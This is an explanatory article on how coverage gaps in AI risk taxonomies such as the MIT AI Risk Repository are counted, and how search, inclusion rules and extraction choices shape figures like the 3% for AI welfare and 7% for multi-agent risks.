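# How coverage gaps in AI risk taxonomies are measured, and how far the findings depend on the method

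## What a coverage gap is and how one is counted

A risk taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into named categories, such as privacy, misinformation or cyberattacks. Academics, companies and governments have written dozens of taxonomies, which only partly overlap. Some researchers have therefore started to collect as many as they can find, translate their categories into one common scheme, and count how often each kind of risk appears. A coverage gap is a category that appears rarely by some stated standard.

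Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 documents for *The AI Risk Repository*, published in the journal *Patterns*, and found two such gaps. AI welfare and rights, which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, appears in two documents (3%). Multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with one another, appear in five (7%). A document counts towards a category if at least one of its risks belongs there, whether the subject takes up a line or a chapter. If one more of the 74 documents had included AI welfare, the figure would be 4%.

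### Risks, hazards and harms

Slattery and colleagues take their definition of risk from the Society for Risk Analysis. They define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" related to developing or deploying AI. A hazard is a thing or condition that could do damage, and a harm is the damage itself. For example, a chatbot that has memorised patients' medical records is a hazard. If it reveals a patient's diagnosis and she loses her job as a result, the lost job is a harm. The risk is the possibility that the chatbot leads to such a loss.

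Some schemes sort only harms. The *Harm Taxonomy* from the AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has 13 types of harm, including physical harm, property damage and financial loss. The initiative uses it to rate reported incidents on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Risk taxonomies are looser, and one list may include a harm (damage to the environment), a hazard (an AI system with dangerous capabilities) and a social condition that makes accidents more likely (a race between developers). So a taxonomy built around harms can lack a category for dangerous capabilities without its author having overlooked anything.

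In a count of this kind, a framework is any taxonomy, classification or structured list of AI risks that the reviewers include, and each included document counts as one framework. The count is a meta-review, which is a review of existing taxonomies and reviews. An ordinary review of bias in AI would cover experiments on biased systems, whereas a meta-review covers lists that have bias as a heading. It measures which risks people have listed and does not measure the risks directly. Many of the figures come from a living database, a public dataset that its maintainers keep updating in dated versions after first publication, so any percentage from it applies to one version.

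### Three measures from one table

In this invented example, a reviewer compares five frameworks, A to E, against four categories of risk. The reviewer records each of a framework's own risk categories and subcategories as a separate entry, then assigns each entry to one of the four categories. The cells below show the number of entries for each framework and category.

| Framework | Privacy | Discrimination | Cyberattacks | Multi-agent risks | Breadth |
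|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 of 4 |
| **Entries (25 in all)** | 8 | 6 | 3 | 8 | |
| **Framework share** | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20% | |
| **Entry share** | 32% | 24% | 12% | 32% | |

This is a coverage matrix, with frameworks as rows and categories as columns. Published versions often show a cross in place of any number that is one or more. Two of the three measures can be calculated from the crosses, but entry share requires the numbers.

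Write n(f, c) for the number of entries from framework f in category c, F for the number of frameworks, and N for the number of entries in the whole table. Then:

- Framework share of c = 100 × (number of frameworks with n(f, c) ≥ 1) ÷ F
- Entry share of c = 100 × (sum of n(f, c) over all frameworks) ÷ N
- Breadth of f = number of categories with n(f, c) ≥ 1

One of the five frameworks covers multi-agent risks, which is a framework share of 20%, and 8 of the 25 entries are about them, which is an entry share of 32%. Multi-agent risks have by far the lowest framework share, so they are the gap by that measure. Their entry share ties with privacy for the highest, and the gap by that measure is cyberattacks, which have the lowest. The same frameworks produce both results because Framework E, a specialist document, divides one subject very finely, and its eight entries count as much as all the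 privacy entries in the other four frameworks.

Breadth describes a framework and the two shares describe a category, but breadth and framework share are both calculated from the same filled cells, of which there are 11 here. Dividing 11 by the five frameworks gives a mean breadth of 2.2 categories, and the four framework shares also add up to 2.2 (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2). A low average framework share is therefore not separate evidence from a low average breadth.

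### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The 3% and the 7% are framework shares from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Researchers at the University of Queensland and the MIT FutureTech research group maintain it. Their co-authors on the *Patterns* paper include people from the Future of Life Institute, KU Leuven and Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks. The repository belongs to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which also keeps datasets of AI incidents, measures against risks, and laws and policies.

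Slattery and colleagues built the database because writers on AI risk use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. They give the example of "privacy", which refers in one framework to a model leaking personal details from its training data and in another to freedom from government surveillance. They also wanted to find risks that everyone misses. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* quotes co-author Neil Thompson as saying that people should notice if everyone focuses on one type of risk and overlooks others "of similar importance". The database alone can't show whether an overlooked risk is of similar importance, because it has no data on how likely or severe each risk is.

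The repository consists of a database and two schemes for sorting its rows. Each row holds one risk entry, with the source's title and authors, a quotation and a page number.

The Causal Taxonomy sorts risks by how they come about, under three headings:

- **Entity:** whether the source attributes the risk to humans, to an AI system, or to something else or nobody in particular.
- **Intent:** whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal, or the source leaves this open.
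- **Timing:** whether it occurs before deployment, after deployment, or at a time that the source leaves open or spreads over both.

Each entry gets exactly one value per heading. For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain is coded as human, intentional and post-deployment. This is the most common combination in the database, with 18% of risks, followed by unintended effects of AI systems after deployment, with 14%. Overall, 62% of risks are coded as occurring after deployment and 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues think the imbalance may deserve attention, but they do not call it a mistake, because the right proportion would depend on how frequent and severe the risks are, and a review of taxonomies does not provide that evidence.

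The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Researchers normally use it to identify coverage gaps.

| Domain | Subdomains | Entry share | Framework share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination & toxicity | 3, including unfair discrimination and exposure to toxic content | 14% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy & security | 2: compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 13% | 67% |
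| 3. Misinformation | 2: false or misleading information; loss of consensus reality | 5% | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors & misuse | 3, including cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud | 16% | 73% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 2: overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 7% | 52% |
| 6. Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 6, including competitive dynamics and governance failure | 19% | 77% |
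| 7. AI system safety, failures & limitations | 6, including lack of robustness, AI welfare and multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

No domain has coverage anywhere near as low as 3%. The least covered, misinformation, appears in nearly half of the frameworks. AI welfare and multi-agent risks both belong to domain 7, which has the highest coverage, and they count as gaps only because the reviewers gave each its own subdomain.

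### Versions

The repository has grown in four steps. The dates and framework counts come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), which lists what each version added.

| Version | Date | Frameworks | Risk entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

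The update gives the number of new categories in version 4 as about 200, but the totals for versions 3 and 4 differ by 113, so the exact totals are safer to cite. The MIT AI Risk Initiative planned in *Repository Updates* (2024) to publish an update every quarter of 2025, but it published two that year. In August 2026 it still listed December 2025 as the latest update, so the percentages in the *Patterns* paper describe the repository at the end of 2025.

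Version 3 added the twenty-fourth subdomain, multi-agent risks, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. This timing matters for the 7% figure. In the coverage matrix that Slattery and colleagues publish, 5 of the 18 frameworks added in versions 3 and 4 (28%) have a cross under multi-agent risks, while none of the 56 earlier frameworks does. Writers on AI risk may have taken up the subject late, or older entries on it may have stayed in the subdomains where the reviewers first put them.

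### The headline results

The median framework in the repository covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the range is 1 to 20. Adding up the published share of frameworks that cover each subdomain gives a mean of about 8.4, close to the median.

The broadest framework, published by Gipiškis and colleagues in 2024, lacks four subdomains, including AI welfare. Those four make up 17% of the scheme. When the repository opened in 2024, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) put the share missing from the most thorough framework at about 30%. The two narrowest frameworks cover one subdomain each. Coghlan and Parker's is about harm to nonhuman animals, and the reviewers classified it under environmental harm. Hammond and colleagues' is about multi-agent risks. Neither was meant to cover the whole field, so their low breadth doesn't indicate an oversight, but it still lowers the average.

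The report by Hammond and colleagues is a real counterpart of framework E in the invented table. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of all entries in the repository, the same share as false or misleading information. Yet false or misleading information appears in 37% of frameworks, and multi-agent risks appear in 7%. A reader with only the entry shares would see no difference between the two. AI welfare is low on both measures, with less than 1% of entries. Its entries split by cause into exact thirds, which suggests there may be as few as three.

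### From documents to a percentage

Between a pile of documents and a figure such as 3%, a reviewer takes six steps.

1. **Choosing the taxonomies.** A search and a set of inclusion rules fix the denominator. For Slattery and colleagues it was 74 documents, or 72 if one leaves out two that yielded no usable risks. AI welfare comes to 3% either way.
2. **Extracting the risks.** The reviewer copies out categories and subcategories as entries and has to decide how finely to divide them. This produced the 1,725 rows.
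3. **Building the categories.** Somebody decides which subjects get a column. Until April 2025 multi-agent risks had none, and so had no percentage either.
4. **Coding.** The reviewer assigns each entry to a category by written rules. In the repository 1,506 entries, or 87%, found a place in the Domain Taxonomy, each in the single subdomain that seemed most relevant. An entry on trading systems that learn to collude could reasonably go to more than one.
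5. **Removing double counting.** The 74 documents include three frameworks from 2021, 2022 and 2023 with the same first author, Laura Weidinger. Each counts as a full framework, although much of their content is the same.
6. **Judging whether the count is too low.** This takes a standard from outside the matrix. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has two candidates among its own datasets: a survey of experts on which risks will cause the most severe harm, and a record of reported incidents. They need not agree on which subjects deserve more room.

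## Choosing which taxonomies to count

Slattery and colleagues found the 74 documents in their denominator by searching databases, following citations and asking experts for recommendations. The documents found by each method covered a different mix of risks.

### The database search

In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues registered their protocol, a public plan of the review, with the Open Science Framework. On 4 April they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven servers for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), including arXiv and SSRN. A record matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained at least one term from each of these groups:

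- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
- "framework", "review" or any word beginning with "taxonom"
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

This search works well for documents whose authors call them risk taxonomies. A philosopher writing about AI welfare may instead use terms such as "moral status" and "rights", and the search would miss a paper with none of the three words in its last group. The one AI welfare framework it found, a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues, has both "risk" and "review" in its title.

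The search string also lacks "survey", "classification" and "overview", although Slattery and colleagues list "overview" among the terms they chose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, entered the repository because an expert suggested it. A paper whose title doesn't match the string can still match through its abstract, so titles alone can't show what the string missed.

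### Screening 17,288 records

The searches and the experts' first suggestions produced 17,288 unique records. Two reviewers first judged the same 23 random records separately and agreed on 21 (91%). For the rest, they used ASReview, a program that sorts records by likely relevance.

The reviewers first labelled 264 random records as relevant or irrelevant. The program used those labels to learn which words tend to occur in relevant records, and it put the unread record most likely to be relevant at the top of the list. Each time a reviewer read and labelled the top record, the program updated its ranking. If the ranking is good, nearly all the relevant records come up early, and the reviewers can stop long before reading every record.

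Slattery and colleagues took their stopping rules from a published procedure called SAFE, which requires all four of these conditions.

| Condition for stopping | Result |
|---|---|
| The reviewers have marked every key paper as relevant | Not met: only three of the four had come up |
| They have screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records | Met |
| They have screened more than 10% of all records | Met |
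| The last 50 records contained nothing relevant | Met |

The reviewers already knew that the key papers were relevant, so they could use them to test whether the ranking worked. The fourth key paper lay several thousand places further down the list, which Slattery and colleagues attribute to a bug in the model. They switched to a neural network that compares texts by meaning instead of word frequency, and the missing paper appeared within the first two records. They continued screening until 50 records in a row were irrelevant. As a final check, they went back through records they had rejected and stopped after 50 without finding a relevant one.

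Altogether they screened 7,945 records and left 9,343, or 54%, unread. The rule about the last 50 records gives weaker assurance than it may seem. If those 50 had been a random sample, up to about 6% of the unread records, or more than 500, could still have been relevant (at 95% confidence). The true figure is probably far lower, because the model ranked those 50 highest among the records then left. But this argument depends on the model's ranking, which had just misplaced one of four known papers.

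The procedure aims to find 95% of the relevant records among those that matched the search string. The 95% is a target, not a measured result, and it excludes documents that the databases never contained.

The reviewers then assessed 91 full texts. One person did most of this work, and a second person, who assessed a tenth of the records, agreed with the first on all of them. They accepted 43 documents for the first version: 21 from the database search, 13 from citation searching and 9 from experts. Citation searching means looking through the references of each accepted document and through later works that cite it. To get the experts' suggestions, the reviewers sent their preliminary list to the people who wrote the accepted documents and to other experts, and asked what was missing.

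### Three routes, three mixes of risks

Experts recommended all 31 documents added since then, and 40 of the 74 overall. The table below combines the published list of where each document came from with the coverage matrix. "Dangerous capabilities" is the subdomain for skills such as deception or weapons development that could let an AI system cause mass harm.

| Route | Documents | Dangerous capabilities | Multi-agent risks | AI welfare |
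|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | 21 | 1 (5%) | 0 | 1 (5%) |
| Citation searching | 13 | 4 (31%) | 0 | 0 |
| Experts, first version | 9 | 3 (33%) | 0 | 0 |
| Experts, later versions | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) | 1 (3%) |
| **All** | **74** | **19 (26%)** | **5 (7%)** | **2 (3%)** |

A reviewer who had relied on the database search alone would have reported that frameworks cover dangerous capabilities about as rarely as AI welfare. The other routes found the subject in roughly a third of frameworks. Within the first version, it appears in 1 of the 21 documents from the database search and in 7 of the 22 from the other two routes. Growing interest in the subject may have increased coverage in the later recommendations, which are newer documents, but it can't explain the difference within the first version. Chance may explain some of that difference, since the numbers are small.

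Unfair discrimination shows the opposite pattern. About four-fifths of the documents from the database search cover it, compared with just over half of those that experts recommended.

Continuing to add recommended documents without updating the April 2024 search helps find the many taxonomies that governments and companies publish as reports. Academic indexes cover these reports poorly, and Slattery and colleagues found in November 2025 that seven of their documents were missing even from Google Scholar. Authors at governments, international bodies and non-governmental organisations wrote 6 of the first 43 documents (14%) and 12 of the 31 later ones (39%).

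The disadvantage is that readers can no longer tell a change in the literature from a change in how documents are found. For example, all five frameworks that include multi-agent risks came from later recommendations. Repeating the search with the original search string would show whether these risks are also becoming more common in papers that nobody recommended.

At least seven of the 31 later additions are dated 2023 or earlier, so they existed when the first search took place. One is *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a 2018 preprint by Everitt and colleagues. The first round either missed or rejected these documents.

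Recommendations also depend on personal connections. Two of the repository's authors, Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery, helped write the 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks. It is one of the two frameworks that cover AI welfare and one of the five that cover multi-agent risks. Another of the repository's authors, Stephen Casper, co-wrote one of the other four frameworks on multi-agent risks. These documents may well deserve inclusion, and experts on AI risk can be expected to write about it. Still, without the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, the share of frameworks covering AI welfare would be 1 in 73 instead of 2 in 74.

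### What the exclusion rules remove

Slattery and colleagues wanted broad, structured classifications of risks that arise in many places and industries. Most of their exclusion rules follow from that aim, and each tends to remove particular hazards.

The repository excludes documents about a single sector or location. This removes hazards that depend on a setting, such as a hospital system that ranks patients wrongly or a grading program that fails a student, unless general frameworks also mention them. Cyberattacks and weapons, for example, appear in 60% of the repository's frameworks, although the rule excludes papers solely about military AI. The losses are greatest for hazards that only one profession discusses.

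The boundary is blurry. The 74 documents include a governance framework for public administration and a test report on a model that predicts credit risk, though the report yielded no usable risks. A related rule excludes documents about a single tool and gives the image generator DALL-E as an example, yet the repository contains an article called *The ethics of ChatGPT*.

The review excluded documents that were not in English because it lacked the resources to find and translate them. Authors in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Germany wrote 55 of the 74 documents, and the published list of countries includes none in Africa. Hazards that people notice when they use AI in other languages or under other legal systems are the most likely to be undercounted. Unequal performance across groups, which includes models that work badly in some languages, appears in 16% of frameworks.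 A multilingual corpus could plausibly raise this figure, but nobody has tested this.

A document also had to propose its own framework. The reviewers wanted to take each risk from its original source, so they excluded texts that only cite or discuss other people's schemes. A taxonomy therefore counts once, whether a hundred companies use it or none do. The rule tends to leave out hazards that people discuss only within established schemes. Literature reviews still qualify if they organize their findings in a new way, and narrative reviews are the most common type of document in the repository.

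Another rule excludes documents that discuss only abstract sources of risk or ways of assessing it. This tends to remove organisational causes, such as a poor safety culture or unclear responsibility within a company. Slattery and colleagues wanted specific risks, and they give "sources of sociotechnical risk" as their example of what they excluded. But one of their four key papers is Steimers and Schneider's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*. They found risks from six subdomains in it, so it is evidently specific enough, but another team could have rejected it under the same rule.

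They also excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and editorials, after pilot searches suggested that these would add many records to screen but few relevant ones. Philosophers often publish in these formats, so this exclusion too may have reduced the number of mentions of AI welfare.

### Single-issue documents and AI welfare

The rule with the clearest effect on coverage gaps excludes documents about only one category of risk. Slattery and colleagues give the example of a paper on types of unfair decision-making. Excluding the many papers like this barely affects the measured coverage of discrimination, because 63% of the general frameworks also cover it. AI welfare lacks such broad coverage in general frameworks, and people who write about it tend to write only about it, so the rule excludes their work.

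Slattery and colleagues cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Sebo and colleagues, in their article but don't include it among their 74 frameworks. The single-category rule alone would exclude it, and the requirement to propose a classification might too. If the reviewers admitted five specialist documents on AI welfare, the share of frameworks covering the topic would rise from 3% to 9% (7 of 79). Admitting sixteen would raise it to 20%.

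The rule is still reasonable, because someone who consults a general list of AI risks needs to know what such lists tend to omit, and specialist papers don't show that. Admitting specialist papers for every subject would bring in far more on discrimination and privacy than on AI welfare, and the framework share would become a measure of how many papers each subject attracts. The low figure for AI welfare shows that general taxonomies rarely include the subject, but it doesn't measure how often researchers discuss it.

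The reviewers did not apply the rule evenly. They included *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, among the 74, although all its coded entries fall in the multi-agent subdomain. The report does offer a structured classification, with three kinds of failure: agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate, agents whose goals conflict, and agents that collude. It also covers many industries. But a taxonomy of unfair decisions could meet both conditions, and such a taxonomy is the rule's own example of what to exclude.

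Another defence of the decision is that what counts as "one category" depends on the scheme. The repository's earlier scheme had no multi-agent category, so a reviewer using it could have spread the report's risks over several subdomains. This makes the decision understandable, but it also means that redrawing the categories can change which documents belong in the corpus.

The repository's two best-known gaps were measured differently, because the count for multi-agent risks includes a specialist document and the count for AI welfare does not. Applying the rule strictly would cut multi-agent risks to 4 of 73 frameworks, or 5%. Counting specialist documents for AI welfare too would raise its share.

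Slattery and colleagues added two of their rules, on single categories and on sources of risk, after registering the protocol. They report this and explain that they wanted to keep only the most relevant documents. Registration lets readers see that reviewers chose their rules before they knew what those rules would exclude. Readers can't see this for a rule added later, even when the reviewers have sensible motives, and the rule that matters most for AI welfare was one of the two added late. The reviewers rejected 48 of the 91 full texts in the first round. They could check the effect of the late rules by coding the texts that fell under them and publishing the shares with and without those texts.

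### Collections chosen for other purposes

Other researchers have started from different documents and found different gaps. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, drew on 8 government policies and 16 company policies. The government policies come from the European Union, the United States and China, and the researchers favoured those with some binding restrictions on generative AI. The company policies come from nine developers and set out what users may not do with a model. Zeng and colleagues read every line, grouped similar prohibitions into 314 detailed risk types, and arranged these under 45 broader categories. They avoided using language models for this work in case a model invented a category.

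Zeng and colleagues sorted the company documents into 13 sets and counted how many sets mention each category. All three of their categories for attacks on computer systems appear in more than 10 sets. The unsafe operation of autonomous systems appears in 6 (46%), which they call a potential gap. In the MIT repository, a 46% share would rank seventh among the 24 subdomains.

Part of the difference comes from the selection of company policies, which left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese developer 01.AI because their policies were too general to add new categories. Excluding them is reasonable when building a taxonomy, but it raises the percentages in a count because it removes documents with few categories. If each of the four firms had contributed one set with no mention of autonomous systems, the share of sets mentioning them would have been 6 of 17, or 35%.

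Zeng and colleagues also excluded responsible scaling policies, in which a company explains how a model's dangerous capabilities will affect the decision to release it. They wanted rules they could compare with legal prohibitions. But scaling policies are the company documents most likely to discuss biological weapons and cyberattacks at length, so AIR 2024 is a poor guide to how much companies write about these dangers.

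AIR 2024 is one of the 74 frameworks, and so are three other works that each focus on a particular subject: Hagendorff's *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), a review by McLean and colleagues of the risks of artificial general intelligence (2023), and a taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, and systemic risks are those that could affect a whole society or economy. Slattery and colleagues name the reviews by Hagendorff and McLean among the few that used a systematic search. The contents of all four works can be compared because the repository's reviewers coded them using the same set of subdomains. The percentages below are shares of all the frameworks in the repository.

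| Work | Subject | Subdomains covered | Includes, though less common elsewhere | Lacks, though common elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Government and company policies | 11 of 24 | Competitive dynamics (21%) | Lack of capability or robustness (56%); AI pursuing its own goals (49%) |
| Hagendorff | Ethics of generative AI | 14 of 24 | Governance failure (27%) | Lack of capability or robustness (56%); disinformation and surveillance (51%) |
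| McLean and colleagues | AGI | 4 of 24 | Competitive dynamics (21%); governance failure (27%) | Unfair discrimination (63%); compromise of privacy (56%) |
| Uuk and colleagues | Systemic risks | 18 of 24 | AI welfare (3%); multi-agent risks (7%) | Compromise of privacy (56%); false information (37%) |

Nearly all discussions of AI ethics cover privacy, but two of these four works don't. A reviewer who collected only papers on AGI might well report privacy as a serious gap. AIR 2024 has no entries in AI system safety, the domain with the highest coverage in the repository. The type of document probably explains this, since a usage policy forbids things that users do and can't forbid a model from having the wrong goals.

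The age of the documents also affects which gaps appear. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) matched the 70 subcategories of an auditing company's scheme against 18 external frameworks, including regulations. They report a gap for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) and explain that the major regulations were written before such systems came into use. A collection weighted towards laws will tend to show gaps for the newest risks.

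### Estimating how many documents are missing

Galdon Clavell and colleagues and Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*) both write that at least 74 risk taxonomies exist. Both take the number from the MIT repository. It counts only the taxonomies that one team found and accepted, so it is a minimum and doesn't indicate how many exist in total.

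Golpayegani and colleagues describe several general schemes that aren't among the 74, including a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a scheme for AI harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the taxonomy of the AI Vulnerability Database. The repository's reviewers may have seen these and rejected them, so their absence is not necessarily an oversight. The OECD's framework, for instance, classifies AI systems rather than risks themselves.

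Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of a population they can't count directly. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch and see what proportion is marked. A reviewer can use the same method to estimate how many documents exist, by treating two independent searches as the two catches.

The numbers in this example are invented. A database search finds 40 taxonomies. Experts who haven't seen the results name 30, and 20 of these are among the 40. The search therefore found 20 of the experts' 30, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the taxonomies that exist, then 40 is two-thirds of the total, and the total is 60. In general, if the searches find *a* and *b* documents and *m* are in both:

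Estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

If one search finds 40 documents, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The two searches found 50 different documents (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are missing.

The method assumes that every document is equally easy to find, that being found by one search doesn't make a document more likely to be found by the other, and that no new documents appear in the meantime. Taxonomies violate the first assumption badly, because famous ones are easy to find by any method. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 40 well-known and 50 obscure taxonomies. The search finds 32 of the well-known ones and 10 of the obscure ones, while the experts name 30 and 5. The overlap is 24 well-known documents and 1 obscure one. The formula gives 42 × 35 ÷ 25, or about 59, but the true total is 90. Nearly all the documents that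 both miss are obscure, and those may be the ones with unusual risks.

Nobody can apply the formula to the MIT repository as it stands, because the overlap is unknown. Slattery and colleagues showed the experts their preliminary list and asked what was missing, so the experts had no reason to name anything already on it. The published data also list only one route by which each document was found. To measure the overlap, the reviewers would have to ask a new group of experts to list taxonomies from memory and then compare the answers with the repository.

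Even a good estimate of how many documents are missing wouldn't show what they contain. If ten were missing, the share of frameworks that include AI welfare could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the ten included it, to 14%, if all of them did.

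## Extracting risks and choosing the unit to count

Once Slattery and colleagues had accepted a document, one of five extractors copied its risks into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet has fields for the name and description of each category and subcategory, and for the page number. The team practised on randomly chosen articles and revised the fields over several rounds. After that, each extractor worked alone, and the group met regularly to settle disagreements.

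The extractors kept the original authors' wording to record what those authors had presented without interpreting it. This also preserves how each author divided the subject, so if one author has a single heading for privacy and another has five, the database holds one row for the first and five for the second.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people extract data from each document would reduce the risk of bias or error. They give agreement rates for screening but none for extraction, so readers can't tell how often two extractors would produce the same rows from the same document.

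### Where one entry ends and the next begins

Categories and subcategories each get their own row in the database. Two pages on PromptRiskDB, a website about threats to AI systems that republishes entries from the repository, show both levels. *Vulnerable AI Agents* reproduces a subcategory that Hammond and colleagues put under "Multi-Agent Security", and *Collusion* reproduces one of their main categories. A category with four subcategories can therefore produce five rows, although the category's row covers the same risks as the other four. Because of this overlap, and because related frameworks repeat one another, the database contains fewer than 1,725 different risks.

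Some documents have more levels than the spreadsheet. A 2024 research agenda by Anwar and colleagues has 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. It is one of nine frameworks that together added 113 rows in version 4, so the extractors can't have given every question a row. For AIR 2024, counting the 45 broader categories and counting the 314 detailed risk types give totals that differ by 269 rows, equal to 16% of the whole database.

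In the invented table of five frameworks, such a choice can change the entry share without changing the framework share. Framework E has eight entries on multi-agent risks, which gives them an entry share of 32% (8 of 25). If the extractor had recorded only E's three main headings, the entry share would be 15% (3 of 20), tied with cyberattacks for the lowest of the four categories. The framework share would still be 20%.

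### Two reversals in the repository

The same effect changes the order of real subdomains. The shares in the table below come from Slattery and colleagues. The other columns are calculated from their coverage matrix and percentages, so most of the entry counts are approximate.

| Subdomain | Entry share | Framework share | Entries | Frameworks | Entries per framework that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
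| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% | 120 | 24 | 5 |
| Unfair discrimination | 6% | 63% | 90 | about 45 | 2 |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% | 53 | 5 | 11 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1% | 16% | 17 | 12 | 1.4 |
| AI welfare and rights | under 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Toxic content ties for first among the 24 subdomains by entry share and for fourteenth by framework share. It has more entries than unfair discrimination, but only about half as many frameworks cover it. Toxic content is easy to split into separate entries, since hate speech, violent material, pornography and profanity can each be listed individually. Frameworks that cover toxic content have an average of five entries on it, while those that cover unfair discrimination have an average of two on that topic. A reviewer who ranked subdomains by entry share might conclude that writers worry more about toxic content than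 about discrimination, even though far more of them include discrimination.

In the other reversal, the choice of measure changes whether multi-agent risks or unequal performance looks more neglected. Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of frameworks and unequal performance in 16%. But unequal performance accounts for only 1% of entries, compared with 3% for multi-agent risks, because most frameworks that include it give it a single entry. AI welfare is the rarest of the 24 subdomains on both measures.

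### How many entries the two best-known gaps rest on

Slattery and colleagues publish rounded percentages for each subdomain, and readers can use them to work out the number of entries when a subdomain is small. For unequal performance, they attribute 24% of entries to humans, 59% to AI systems and 18% to neither or to an unclear cause, which matches 4, 10 and 3 entries out of 17. The more detailed breakdown for multi-agent risks matches 53 entries. That would be 3.5% of all entries with a subdomain, at the upper limit of what rounds to the published 3%, so the true number may differ slightly.

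At least 15 of the 53 entries come from Hammond and colleagues. Their report has ten main headings (three kinds of failure and seven factors that contribute to them), and PromptRiskDB also reproduces at least five of its subcategories, including *Swarm Attacks* and *Cascading Security Failures*. The report can have supplied at most 49, because the other four frameworks that cover multi-agent risks must have at least one entry each. Removing it would lower the entry share by at least a quarter, from 3.5% to between 0.3% and 2.5%. The framework share would fall by about a fifth, from 5 in 74 to 4 in 73.

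The even split among the AI welfare entries suggests that there are three: one on an unintended result of human decisions, one with a human cause and unclear intent, and one with an AI cause and unclear intent. Six or nine entries would also fit the percentages, but only if they were split just as evenly.

Because the three entries come from two frameworks, one framework has only one of them. An extractor who missed that entry, or merged it into a broader one about ethics, would have halved the framework share from 2 in 74 to 1 in 74. Framework share is usually less sensitive to extraction than entry share, but not when a single entry determines whether a framework is counted.

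### Entries that the reviewers could not code

The reviewers assigned 1,506 of the 1,725 entries to the Domain Taxonomy and 1,480 to the Causal Taxonomy, leaving 219 (13%) without a domain and 245 (14%) without causes. They report that 136 of the entries without causes contained too little information and 87 did not fit their definition of risk. They also mention other reasons, such as descriptions too broad to code, which would account for the remaining 22. They give the same two main reasons for the missing domains, but without separate numbers.

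One entry, the heading "Governance - Regulation" from an earlier taxonomy, did not meet the definition because the taxonomy did not describe how regulation was itself a risk. Another entry, on damage to political and economic institutions, was too broad to code.

The published entry shares for the seven domains add up to 100%, so they leave these rows out of the denominator. If the denominator were all 1,725 entries, the share for AI system safety would fall from 26% to 23%. Every other domain's share would fall in the same proportion, so the order wouldn't change. The order could change if the excluded entries were mostly about a few subjects.

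Some evidence suggests that vague wording is more common for some subjects than others. Among the entries the reviewers did code, they recorded the intent as unclear or mixed for 64% of those on toxic content and 59% of those on the loss of a shared reality, compared with 11% for disinformation and surveillance and 6% for unequal performance. But these percentages can't show which subjects lost the most entries, because an entry can be vague about intent and clear about its subject. For example, "hate speech" on a list of harmful outputs doesn't indicate whether anybody wanted the model to produce it, but a coder can easily place it under toxic content.

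Both examples of rejected entries concern institutions and regulation, which suggests that the losses affect social and political risks more than technical ones. A weakened institution takes more words to describe than a leaked password. Two examples are weak evidence, though, and the reviewers may have chosen them because they were easy to understand.

AI welfare could also lose entries at this step. A coder could reasonably reject a heading such as "the moral status of machines" because it describes a philosophical question rather than an unfortunate occurrence. If 2 of the 219 entries without a domain were about AI welfare, and came from two frameworks not already counted as covering it, the share of frameworks that cover it would double to 5%. Two more entries on unfair discrimination would hardly change that topic's share of 63%.

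The reviewers could test this by grouping the rejected entries roughly by subject and publishing the total for each group. An entry on political and economic institutions is too vague for a subdomain but might still fit the domain of socioeconomic harms. Slattery and colleagues already coded some risks at domain level only, so their method allows such entries.

### Mentions and substantive treatment

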